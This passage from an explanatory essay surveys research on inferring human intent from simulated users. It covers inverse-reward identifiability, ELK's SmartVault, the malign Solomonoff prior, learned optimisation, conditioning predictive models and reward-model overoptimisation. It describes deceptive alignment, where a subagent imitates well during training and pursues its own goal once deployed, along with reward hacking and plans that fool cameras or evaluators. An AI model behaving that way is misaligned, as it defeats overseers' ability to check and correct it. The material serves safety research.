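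The claim that sensible explanations are longer is an acknowledged conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest program. But the problem of opposites remains even if the conjecture is false, and including a program's running time in the measure of simplicity doesn't solve it.

People still infer each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these, but an AI might need only a few of them to learn the rest from data.

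### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano described a similar difficulty as the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. It is easy only compared with the real task, where data and computing power are limited, and he thought it was still wide open.

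A perfect predictor of the user would throw away the warranty exactly when the user would. To do better than the user, the robot must treat throwing away the warranty as an error, but not throwing away the envelopes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" in learning what people want. Developers can't train that model by rewarding accurate predictions, because an accurate predictor has to predict the errors too.

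He also doubted that there was a neat answer. People's decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with a little random noise added. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what users mean by a request such as "tidy my desk".

This matters less in narrow tasks. People driving from one place to another behave fairly rationally, so a simple model of their errors is good enough. Christiano thinks the same approach probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. Handling the items on a desk probably falls somewhere in between. A robot can assume that what people do with envelopes and cups usually reflects what they want, but this assumption is less safe for a will the user hasn't looked at in twenty years.

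### What a simulated human adds

Developers can run tests on a simulated user that they could never run on a real one. They can show the user a desk on Friday, when the user is tired, and show the same desk on Monday, when the user is rested and has no memory of Friday. They can also let the user throw away a washing machine's warranty, make the machine break a month later, and ask whether the user regrets it.

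The answers are useful, but Christiano's table already contains them, because it includes the person's reply to every question. Suppose the simulated user says, "I never meant to throw that away." This is good evidence of a mistake if people usually say what they mean. On the anti-rational explanation, the user wanted to throw it away and is now saying the opposite of what would serve that aim. Nobody would believe this, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people's words relate to their wants. That assumption is very plausible when the question is about a warranty, but less so when it is about why someone keeps old love letters.

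Looking inside the simulated person might provide more evidence than asking questions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. If she calls his bet, she might want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she might be in love with him and hope to lose because his confidence suggests that he has an even better hand. Someone who could see whether Alice was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell whether she wanted to win or lose.

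Inspecting the calculation works only if the observer knows what its parts represent. A programmer can label a variable "chance of winning", but neurons have no labels. Inspection would make more sense for a brain emulation than for a language model playing a user, because the language model may produce the user's answers by a process quite unlike the user's own.

In a forum discussion of his problem, Christiano saw no reason why a search with unlimited data and computing power would find a person's real goal. He was responding to a reader who proposed describing a general agent in a few lines of mathematics, leaving a space for its goal, and having a computer search for the version that best explains human behaviour. The reader argued that this would make the problem easy, because whatever the search put in the space would be the human's goal. Christiano agreed that the search would find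 an excellent predictor, but the space might contain a rule that rewards whatever the person is about to do, which is the rational explanation again. The developers would then have a perfect simulation of a human but would still have to decide what to do with it.

The reader then wrote out the equations and conceded that the world model and the goal representation could stand in for each other. He proposed limiting the world model to roughly the complexity of the human cortex, and training it before the goal so that the two would stay separate. This might help, but it adds an assumption about how brains work, whereas the original claim was that data alone would be enough.

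His argument was stronger for video games. He said an AI that watches people play could work out that they are trying to score points and then play better than they do. Christiano agreed that it probably could, but only by relying heavily on a prior for simple goals and treating many of the players' moves as mistakes. Scoring points is a simple goal, and there is little reason to expect that what people want from their desks is equally simple.

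Developers could also leave the goal implicit and have the AI ask the simulated person whether things seem to be going well. But an AI trained this way may learn only to predict what its evaluators will say.

### Saying how people go wrong

A more direct response is to tell the learner what kinds of mistakes people make. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She puts it off until the last day, then does it. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise will infer after six days that she doesn't care about the paper, since a rational person would either start at once or never start. When she finishes it, the learner attributes her behaviour mostly to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares.

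Another learner allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the near future, so that tomorrow always looks like a better day to work. It never became confident that she didn't care.

The second learner did better because the errors it considered included the right one. If Alice had been waiting for a colleague to send her some data, neither learner would have considered the true explanation. Similar problems arise when the person being observed lacks information. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew may conclude that they wanted a walk. This problem is easier to handle with simulated users, because developers control much of what they have been told.

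A learner can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another learner infers the real goal but has the schedule slightly wrong, so it mispredicts two days, and a developer who chose the more accurate learner would reject it. The details of how the person works might reveal the goal, but the simpler, mistaken model could still predict better overall. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions that depend closely on what the person wants, although this requires some idea of which predictions those are.

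### Working out new wants from old ones

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is more optimistic. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he calls the difficulty of predicting all of someone's values from a limited sample the *value generalisation problem*, and points out that people solve it constantly. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

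In his view, this is possible because people want many things for the sake of other things. For example, someone wants a flu vaccine because they don't want flu. He proposes calculating the value V of an outcome o from its intrinsic value r(o) and the difference it makes to other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The impact of o on an outcome x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not occur.

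Suppose a tax refund is worth 100 to a user and no refund is worth 0. The user believes the chance of a refund is 95% with the receipts and 15% without them. If the user doesn't care about receipts for their own sake, keeping them is worth 95 − 15 = 80. Once the refund has arrived and nobody will ask for the receipts again, they are worth nothing. A robot could work this out without having seen the user do anything with a receipt. It could also infer that the user wants to keep the old will, because the will affects who inherits the house.

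If most wants are connected like this, the answers to the 924 unanswered questions are not independent, and the right prior would narrow them down a great deal. This is probably the best reason to expect that intent can be learned from a sample. These connections also help with emergencies that no simulated user has considered, since most of them threaten things we already know people want.

The approach still requires assumptions about error, because the robot has to learn the basic wants from behaviour or answers, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The robot also has to know what the user believes. Some wants, such as a fondness for straight piles, may not serve any further purpose, so the robot has to learn them one at a time.

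de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about false beliefs. His example is a person who wants to smoke only because they believe it is harmless. Suppose the user thinks the tax office no longer asks for receipts and tells the robot to throw them away. The formula can give the value of the receipts according to the user's beliefs or according to the facts, but it can't determine which of these the user meant.

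### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong has since worked on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the concepts behind a goal to situations where they no longer clearly apply. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of an AI that gets rewarded for pictures of smiling people. Every smiling picture has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling one has "sad". Then the AI learns to change the text, so it can produce a sad face labelled "happy". The old data don't determine whether it should get a reward for that.

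Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two features no longer occur together and to produce several possible interpretations of the reward. Examples without answers can help. A sample of unlabelled desks that included an old will in a careful frame would show that age and neglect don't always go together.

The AI could then choose something acceptable to all the candidates. Armstrong suggests adding up the logarithms of their scores, so that a very low score from one candidate counts heavily. Suppose binning the will scores 10 under "discard old papers" and 1 under "discard unwanted papers", while putting it in a box scores 4 and 5. The bin has the higher total if the AI adds the scores (11 to 9), but the box does if it adds their logarithms (3.0 to 2.3).

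Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that the number of candidate intentions is unlimited. For example, a person who wants a high bank balance might in principle want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, which is always growing, reaches a certain length. Nothing the person has done so far would rule this out, and no compromise is possible between wanting a high balance and wanting a low one. Armstrong replied that the AI should ignore such a sudden reversal unless there is evidence for it, just as scientists ignore theories in which the laws of nature suddenly change for no reason.

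This is sensible, but it relies on a human judgement about which changes matter. Armstrong accepts that combining candidates conservatively is a placeholder for a better method, and that it does not work when values are directly opposed. The AI therefore needs some other reason to reject the anti-rational explanation before it looks for a compromise. He also says that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and he regards this mainly as a question for experiments.

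### Asking where the rules disagree

If the learner has several candidate rules, it can look for cases where they disagree and ask about those. One question about an old will can rule out more candidates than a thousand questions about envelopes, because the rules all agree about envelopes.

ReQueST, a method that Siddharth Reddy and colleagues published in 2019, used a learned model of an environment to invent possible sequences of events, including ones on which several learned reward models disagreed. A user then scored them, so the agent could learn that something was dangerous without having to do it. In a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, the resulting reward models worked better in changed conditions than those from earlier methods. But the users were simulated and scored events using each task's true reward function, so the experiment tested whether the method chose useful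 events for users to score, not whether it could separate what users wanted from their mistakes.

Choosing questions well also depends on having a manageable list of candidates. A good question might eliminate half of them. At that rate, about nine questions would reduce 472 candidates to one, but 2^924 candidates would take 924 questions, which means asking about every kind of paper the learner hasn't already covered. If the right rule is not on the list, the learner may stop asking once the remaining candidates all give the same answers, even though they are all wrong.

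The questions that best separate the candidate intentions will often be strange, because the candidates already agree on ordinary cases. Researchers have mostly compared simulated people with real ones on ordinary survey questions and familiar tasks, so they know less about how well the simulations answer strange questions, which are the answers the learner would rely on most. Developers could check some of these answers by asking real people the same questions, but real people may not have a settled opinion about them.

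## How a learner can fit every answer and still aim at something else

A learner can match every answer its simulated users give, including answers to well-chosen questions about old wills, and still not do what users mean. It may have learned to predict what its evaluators would say (evaluator prediction). Or it may contain a process with its own aims that produces the right answers for now. Neither failure lowers its training score.

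### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates evaluator prediction with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI considers many action sequences and uses a learned predictor to forecast what a camera would show after each one. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them.

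Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look perfect. But the predictor forecast that video correctly, so its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second output to the predictor, called a *reporter*, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

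People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so any tampering would be obvious. People hope the reporter will still answer truthfully in cases they can't follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training perfectly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The other reporter uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Christiano and colleagues call it a "human simulator", but "evaluator predictor" is a clearer name because it is a learner, not one of the simulated humans who supply answers.

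In the desk example, suppose simulated users see a photograph of the result and answer the question "Are all the receipts still there?" A reporter then learns from their answers.

| What the robot did | What the photograph shows | Direct translator | Evaluator predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the receipts in order | A full stack | Yes | Yes |
| Threw them in the bin | A bin full of receipts | No | No |
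| Shredded half and put the rest on a pad of blank paper | What looks like a full stack | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, where the simulated user would also answer "yes". A robot that chose its plans using the evaluator predictor's answers would have no reason to avoid the shredder.

Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them would be sensible. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of the cameras, and the researchers would rather people didn't have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

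The SmartVault example shows that this training could produce the wrong reporter, but it doesn't show that this would usually happen. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that fails in some consistent situation, however unlikely. They also find it plausible that training would produce a direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

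### Why the wrong reporter may be easier to learn

The labels come from people who watched videos, so an evaluator predictor describes exactly how the labels arose. If people ever make a mistake, only the evaluator predictor reproduces it, so training favours the evaluator predictor over the direct translator.

Even a few mistakes by the simulated users could strongly favour the evaluator predictor over the translator. Suppose photographs mislead the users in 1% of cases, and each reporter gives a probability of 99% to its own answer. In 10,000 cases, the reporters agree 9,900 times. In each of the other 100, the evaluator predictor gives the users' answer a probability of 99% and the translator gives it 1%. The data therefore favour the evaluator predictor by a factor of 99^100, or about 10^200. If the prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, the translator would have to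 be more than 660 bits shorter to outweigh this.

Asking more simulated users of the same kind makes this worse, because a million answers would contain 10,000 such mistakes. Even if the users never made mistakes, a million answers would not change the odds. The users all draw the same kind of conclusion from the same kind of photograph, so their answers depend on the photograph and not on what happened to the receipts.

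Simulated users may also make the evaluator predictor easier to learn. Predicting a real person's beliefs takes a detailed model of that person, which could make translation the simpler option. But a simulated user is a program, often a language model much like the learner, so the learner may start with most of what it needs to predict the user's answers.

A different kind of label would help more. In a simulated office, developers know where every receipt went, so they could label the shredder case "no" themselves. This would rule out a reporter that predicts the answers of someone who has seen only the photograph, but not one that predicts the answers of someone better informed, such as a person who has also looked in the shredder. That second reporter would fail when a plan defeated both checks. Christiano and colleagues consider several richer data sets, then several ways to steer training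 towards honest answers, and argue that none of them is sufficient in the worst case.

The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-played user may be a mild real-world example, since it learned to score well with language-model judges but not with real people.

### Letting people judge the rule

One proposed remedy is to have people, rather than a neural network, decide how a rule should extend to new cases. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a forum post based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. A network may learn to label a photograph "husky" when the bottom half has many white pixels. A person who read that rule would find it absurd and prefer one that described a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

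The method searches for a set of written instructions, z. People rate how plausible the instructions are before seeing any data, and how plausible each label y is for a photograph x if the instructions are correct. Since people cannot rate everything, models learn to imitate both kinds of rating. The search then looks for the instructions that maximise

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the labelled photographs. People use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model trained on those labels handles the rest. The model never has to generalise from snow to grass, because people have already done so.

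For the desk, the candidates might be "discard old papers" and "discard unwanted papers". If both fit the answers equally well, their sums are the same and their scores differ only by the human prior. If people think the rule about unwanted papers is 50 times as likely to be what users mean, its score is higher by ln 50, or about 3.9. It is then chosen even if a neural network would find the rule about age easier to learn.

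This could also help with evaluator prediction. An evaluator predictor gives the answer a person would reach from the photograph, whereas imitative generalisation aims for the answer a person would give after learning everything in the data. If the data showed that shredders destroy receipts without leaving a gap in the stack, the instructions could include that fact.

The hardest part is finding a form for z that people can understand and that can express everything a network could learn. Plain text might be impossibly long, and it is hard to search because it can't be improved in small, smooth steps. The post suggests asking people to propose instructions and training a model to make similar proposals. But some knowledge is hard to put into words. A blind person given only written instructions for recognising a husky would have to work through the photograph pixel by pixel, and it is unclear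 how anyone could write useful instructions about protein folding.

Another option is to make z a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But the notes could be wrong, and a network whose snow detector is labelled "husky detector" would fit the training photographs just as well. People would have to notice that the detector responds to snow even when there are no ears, tail or fluffy coat. Nobody knows whether people could understand such a network well enough to use everything it has learned. The post describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

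Using simulated people to rate the instructions would add another difficulty, because a simulation that matches someone's survey answers may not rate the same rules as plausible as that person would. Raters generated by one model might all prefer rules about age.

Removing the distribution shift also controls only average performance. Suppose a robot trains on 10,000 labelled cases and then handles 100,000 similar ones, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disastrous decision each time. It has about a 90% chance of making no disastrous decisions in training, but a 63% chance of making at least one in use. If an agent inside the learner chose when to fail, it could do much more damage than a random fault.

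### The shortest program that types like a person

A program can reproduce a person's behaviour without being a model of that person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned about this a few months before he published a design that defines a person partly through a search for programs that explain brain scans. The simplest program might describe the whole universe and so fail to isolate the person. It might also describe a more powerful agent that simulates the person and can interfere with the result.

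Xu (2020) works through a later version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to every program that could have produced the data, and the weight halves for each extra bit of length. Suppose someone uses it to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from the beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, so simulating an entire universe could count as simpler than simulating a person, because the universe might have simple starting conditions. However, the program would also have to specify where to find the person's keyboard.

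Xu compares this to an awkward programming language in which programmers must write every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and use that command. Doing so bypasses any safety features the awkward language had.

Similarly, the shortest program that makes a given prediction might simulate a universe containing intelligent life. Very simple rules may be enough to produce one. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, people have built patterns that grow forever. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent inhabitants, compared with about a million bytes to describe the circumstances of an important decision on Earth. If those inhabitants realised that someone was using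 the prior to make decisions, they could predict that person's world correctly for years, so that the program fit the data perfectly, and then change one prediction to get something they wanted.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns against its users need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the turn doesn't have to be written into the program if the inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves.

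Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make a stronger objection in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that the inhabitants would have to choose which world to imitate from some collection of important, exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter think a program that chose from that collection directly, without simulating the inhabitants, would be much shorter. Simulating the inhabitants wouldn't shorten the instructions for locating the keyboard either, since the inhabitants would have to locate it too.

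Cole Wyeth, who proposed alignment by uploading, shared this scepticism but partly changed his mind. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the Solomonoff prior does not include the assumption that it is running on a computer, so extra bits are needed to explain why its data come from an intelligent observer rather than a dust cloud. If the data came from simulators interested only in decision-makers, that explanation would take almost no extra bits. But the simulators would also need a simple universe, early intelligent life, enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence worlds they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question matters outside theory.

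The argument applies most directly to designs such as Hibbard's learning agent. In practice, developers train neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps, so they have more reason to worry about what kind of process the training produces.

### Goals that form during training

Training can produce a network that makes its own plans, which researchers call *learned optimisation*. The goal behind those plans only has to lead to the right outputs in training, so it may differ from the one the developers intended.

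*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The AI cook that added onions to a partner's tomato soup is close to this, since it still cooked skilfully. A robot that had learned to make surfaces look bare could do well in a hundred offices and then put a child's drawing in the recycling. The robot hides nothing, so developers who thought to include a drawing in their tests would discover the problem.

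*Deceptive alignment* would be harder to find. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described the possibility in *Risks from learned optimization* (2019). Cohen and Hutter restate it for a network that learns to imitate people:

1. Training produces a subagent, a part of the network that chooses outputs to achieve some goal.
2. The subagent understands that a poor imitation during training will cause its parameters to change, which might change its goal.
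3. It therefore imitates people well until training ends.
4. In use, it acts on its own goal.

If the tidying robot worked this way and recognised a test, it would leave the drawing on the table. Hubinger and his co-authors claimed only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter also note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve learning from rewards (reinforcement learning) rather than from imitation.

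### Asking for a person and getting an AI

A predictor with no goals can also cause trouble if it predicts the wrong thing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record. The camera is the whole process that collects text from the internet and turns it into training data. A prompt conditions the model on certain text having appeared in front of this camera, and the model predicts what text would come next.

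The developer may want a person's answers but can only prompt the model with text. The words "written by a careful accountant" are only evidence that an accountant wrote what follows. As AI systems write more of the world's text, the model may predict that an AI system wrote the answer, without anyone noticing.

Suppose a developer asks for a document in which one user gives careful answers to 200 questions about their desk. Imagine that AI systems wrote 10% of all such questionnaires, and that 40% of the AI-written ones are this long and careful, compared with 2% of the human ones. The probability that an AI wrote the document is then

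(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 69%

The developer would get an unusually thorough simulated user, but the model would probably be simulating an AI rather than a human. If it is predicting an ordinary chatbot, the answers may merely be too polite and too coherent. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned that a predictor might imitate an AI with harmful aims. Such an AI could answer as a person would for as long as that served its aims, so its answers would not necessarily look odd.

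They propose choosing prompts and other conditions that make a human author much more likely. They are fairly optimistic about predictors in general because predicting text is a simple goal, and they think training is more likely to instil a simple goal correctly. They consider careful prediction the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from language models.

### Is imitation safe?

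Cohen and Hutter go further and argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Since training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts this outcome needs to explain very carefully how it would happen.

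Cohen and Hutter examine six such explanations. One is that a good predictor must contain a subagent that decides what to think about, and that this subagent might try to take over the world to improve its predictions. They reply that during training, the subagent's choices affect nothing outside the predictor's own calculation. A model of the world in which this stays true fits everything the subagent has experienced and is simpler than one in which it changes, so the subagent has no reason to plan beyond the calculation.

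Another argument is that anything able to imitate a planner must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A system that imitates someone trying to manufacture computers may work out which emails to send and which payments to make, but this produces no computers unless something sends the emails and makes the payments.

On deceptive alignment, they argue that the supposed subagent does almost nothing useful in training, because another part of the network works out what a person would do and the subagent merely approves the result. They therefore expect training to replace the subagent with something simpler or use its parameters for something more useful. Similarly, a network that had learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio clips would lose its ability to identify the artists if its training continued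 only on pictures.

Cohen and Hutter admit that this last argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the subagent and the imitator share parameters, training cannot easily weaken one without affecting the other. They still expect pressure against the subagent, but the case is less clear. Such sharing is a realistic possibility, since language models use the same parameters at every position in a text.

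The basic argument also has a weakness, because training corrects only the differences from human behaviour that show up in training. A system that took over the world would be easy to distinguish from a person, but it might not do anything like that until after training. Good imitation on ordinary tasks is some evidence of how the system will behave later, but doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and Hutter can reply that nobody has given a convincing reason why the system would change its behaviour so drastically, which is a good reply for a system trained only on human actions.

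The argument is less convincing for a system trained on internet text. AI systems wrote some of that text, so a system that imitated it perfectly would sometimes be imitating an AI rather than a person. The text also describes how developers train and use language models. Cohen and Hutter argue that modelling how one's own choices affect the world adds complexity beyond knowing about the world. But they do not estimate how much, and it is presumably less when the training data explain those effects.

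Their conclusion is also too narrow for a DWIM AI. An imitation of a user could be safe in their sense and still repeat the user's mistakes, such as throwing away the washing machine's warranty.

Cohen and Hutter also say that their argument does not extend to reinforcement learning agents or to other systems that plan over long periods, which they consider a serious danger. In the proposal to learn intent from simulated humans, the simulated users may be pure imitators, but the robot that learns from them scores possible outcomes with a reward model and searches for actions that lead to a high score. The further ahead it plans, the more it resembles the systems that worry Cohen and Hutter.

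## What testing the learned model can establish

The obvious way to test whether a tidying robot has learned the right rule is to have it tidy many desks and count its mistakes. Simulated users make this easy, so we should work out how much a long run of successes would prove.

### How many tests are enough

If the robot fails on a fraction p of desks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A robot that fails on 1% of desks would pass 300 tests in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so after 300 straight passes developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, after n straight passes they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3.

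Arbital's warning about users who stop checking contrasts a machine that works "99% of the time" with one that works "99.999999% of the time". The second figure allows one failure in 100 million. The table shows how many passes each standard requires, and how long one person would take to supply the answers at one a minute, eight hours a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures | Time for one person |
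|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 17 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1,700 years |

The strict requirement in the last row is reasonable for a widely used system. If a million households each make ten requests a day, a failure rate of one in 100 million means one failure every ten days on average, while a rate of 1% means 100,000 failures a day.

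Simulated users make 300 million tests feasible. If each test takes a second and a thousand run at once, they will take three and a half days. But the tests must be independent, and tidying the same desk fifty times provides much less evidence than tidying fifty different desks. If the robot fails and developers retrain it, they must start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different robot. They must also use new desks, because the retrained robot may have memorised the old ones.

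### When the test desks differ from the real ones

The 3/n rule applies only to desks drawn from the same source as the test desks. For any other source there is a simple limit:

real failure rate ≤ test failure rate + D

D is the *total variation distance* between the simulated cases and the real ones. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of cases, between how often a set comes up in simulation and how often it comes up in reality. The desks on which the robot fails are one such set, so the robot's real and simulated failure rates can't differ by more than D.

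Suppose one real desk in a hundred has a child's drawing on it, no simulated desk does, and the two sources otherwise match. D is then 1%. If the model passes 300 million tests on simulated desks, developers can say that its real failure rate is at most 1.000001%. Passing 300 tests on real desks would have given them a limit of 1%, so the much larger number of simulated tests gives no stronger guarantee.

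This is a worst case. The robot may treat drawings correctly, but no number of passed tests on other desks would show that. If the simulation produces some desks too rarely, developers can compensate by giving those tests more weight, but they can't do this for a kind of desk it never produces.

D is probably larger than 1%. Even good survey simulations put at least 3% of answers in the wrong place on a single question, and the distance for a whole conversation is at least as large as for any one answer in it.

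### Why a low error rate is not enough

So far the robot has only handled the desks it is given. A robot that plans also chooses which outcomes to bring about, and this makes rare errors much more common.

A reward model that scores plans for tidying a desk might be right about 999 plans in every 1,000 but score the remaining one, which hides half the receipts, above all the good ones. A robot that picks a plan at random will choose a bad one 0.1% of the time. If it instead considers 1,000 independent plans and picks the one with the highest score, it will choose a bad plan whenever there is at least one among them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 5,000 plans the chance is over 99%, even though the reward model is just as accurate, because picking the highest score selects for the model's mistakes.

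*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a distribution shift that the training itself causes. The reward model learns from one distribution of replies, and the assistant then learns to produce a different one, including some replies that never occurred in the original data. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this with experiments. Reward models that were accurate on replies from a standard dataset, but inaccurate on replies from the assistant being trained, trained it poorly and tended to cause *reward hacking*, in which the learned score goes up while performance on the real goal gets worse.

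*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a learned reward and a true reward "hackable" if any change of behaviour could raise the first while lowering the second. A reward model that ruled this out would be safe however hard the robot optimised it, but the test is so strict that an imperfect model will almost always fail.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a more practical one. It starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A *proxy* is a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

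In one simulation, a few automated cars try to improve the flow of traffic. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, a sensible choice because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. When optimised for average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved fast, which raised the average speed, but the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

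Their main theorem limits how badly this can turn out. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. If the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the base policy's. For example, if a robot does only the best-scoring tenth of its ordinary behaviour, it does each of those things ten times as often as before, and χ² is 10 − 1 = 9.

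The next table applies the theorem to a reward model with a correlation of 0.9, which most developers would be very happy with. It assumes that scores under the base policy follow a bell curve.

| The robot keeps to the best-scoring | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tenth | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 |
| Ten-thousandth | 9,999 | 3.96 | −44 |

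A mild preference for high scores is certain to help. When the robot accepts only the top hundredth, the theorem no longer rules out a loss, and by the last row it rules out almost nothing. A negative number means only that a loss is possible, since the reward model's errors may be harmless. But a test on ordinary behaviour would measure the same correlation, 0.9, in every row.

The theorem also suggests penalising the robot for departing from the base policy, but it matters how developers measure the departure. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy that counted the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy dose by dose, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. In that simulation, penalties improved on the base policy when they were based on the situations the policy led to, but not when they were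 based on single actions.

### Marking the learner against a known preference

To use the theorem, developers need to know the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, and with real users nobody has the true one. Simulated users have a great advantage here, because developers can write down a user's preferences first, generate answers from them, and then mark the learner against what they wrote. (This requires a user whose preferences someone has specified, like the Minecraft builder with a hidden plan. The preferences of a brain emulation would be as hard to read as anybody's.)

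In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people who usually judge an assistant's replies with a large "gold" reward model. It judged 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models learned from 90% of these judgments. The researchers then optimised replies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the replies' true quality.

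The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n replies and keep the one the small model likes best. For this method the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the assistant's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n selection, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 replies. By d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, it would be back to where it started, and all that searching would have achieved nothing. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula with n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it held.

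They argue that random noise in the small model is unlikely to explain the fall, because under fairly ordinary assumptions noise would only slow the improvement. They attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the small model may keep rewarding length even after the answers become tedious.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models were barely better than guessing, but beyond that more data raised the gold score, which is encouraging for anyone who can generate unlimited answers. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out data were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size, so ordinary test results carry some information. But a test that measures only averages may miss differences among the highest-scoring replies. *Reward Model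 Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that these differences affect training most, and proposes comparing whole distributions of scores.

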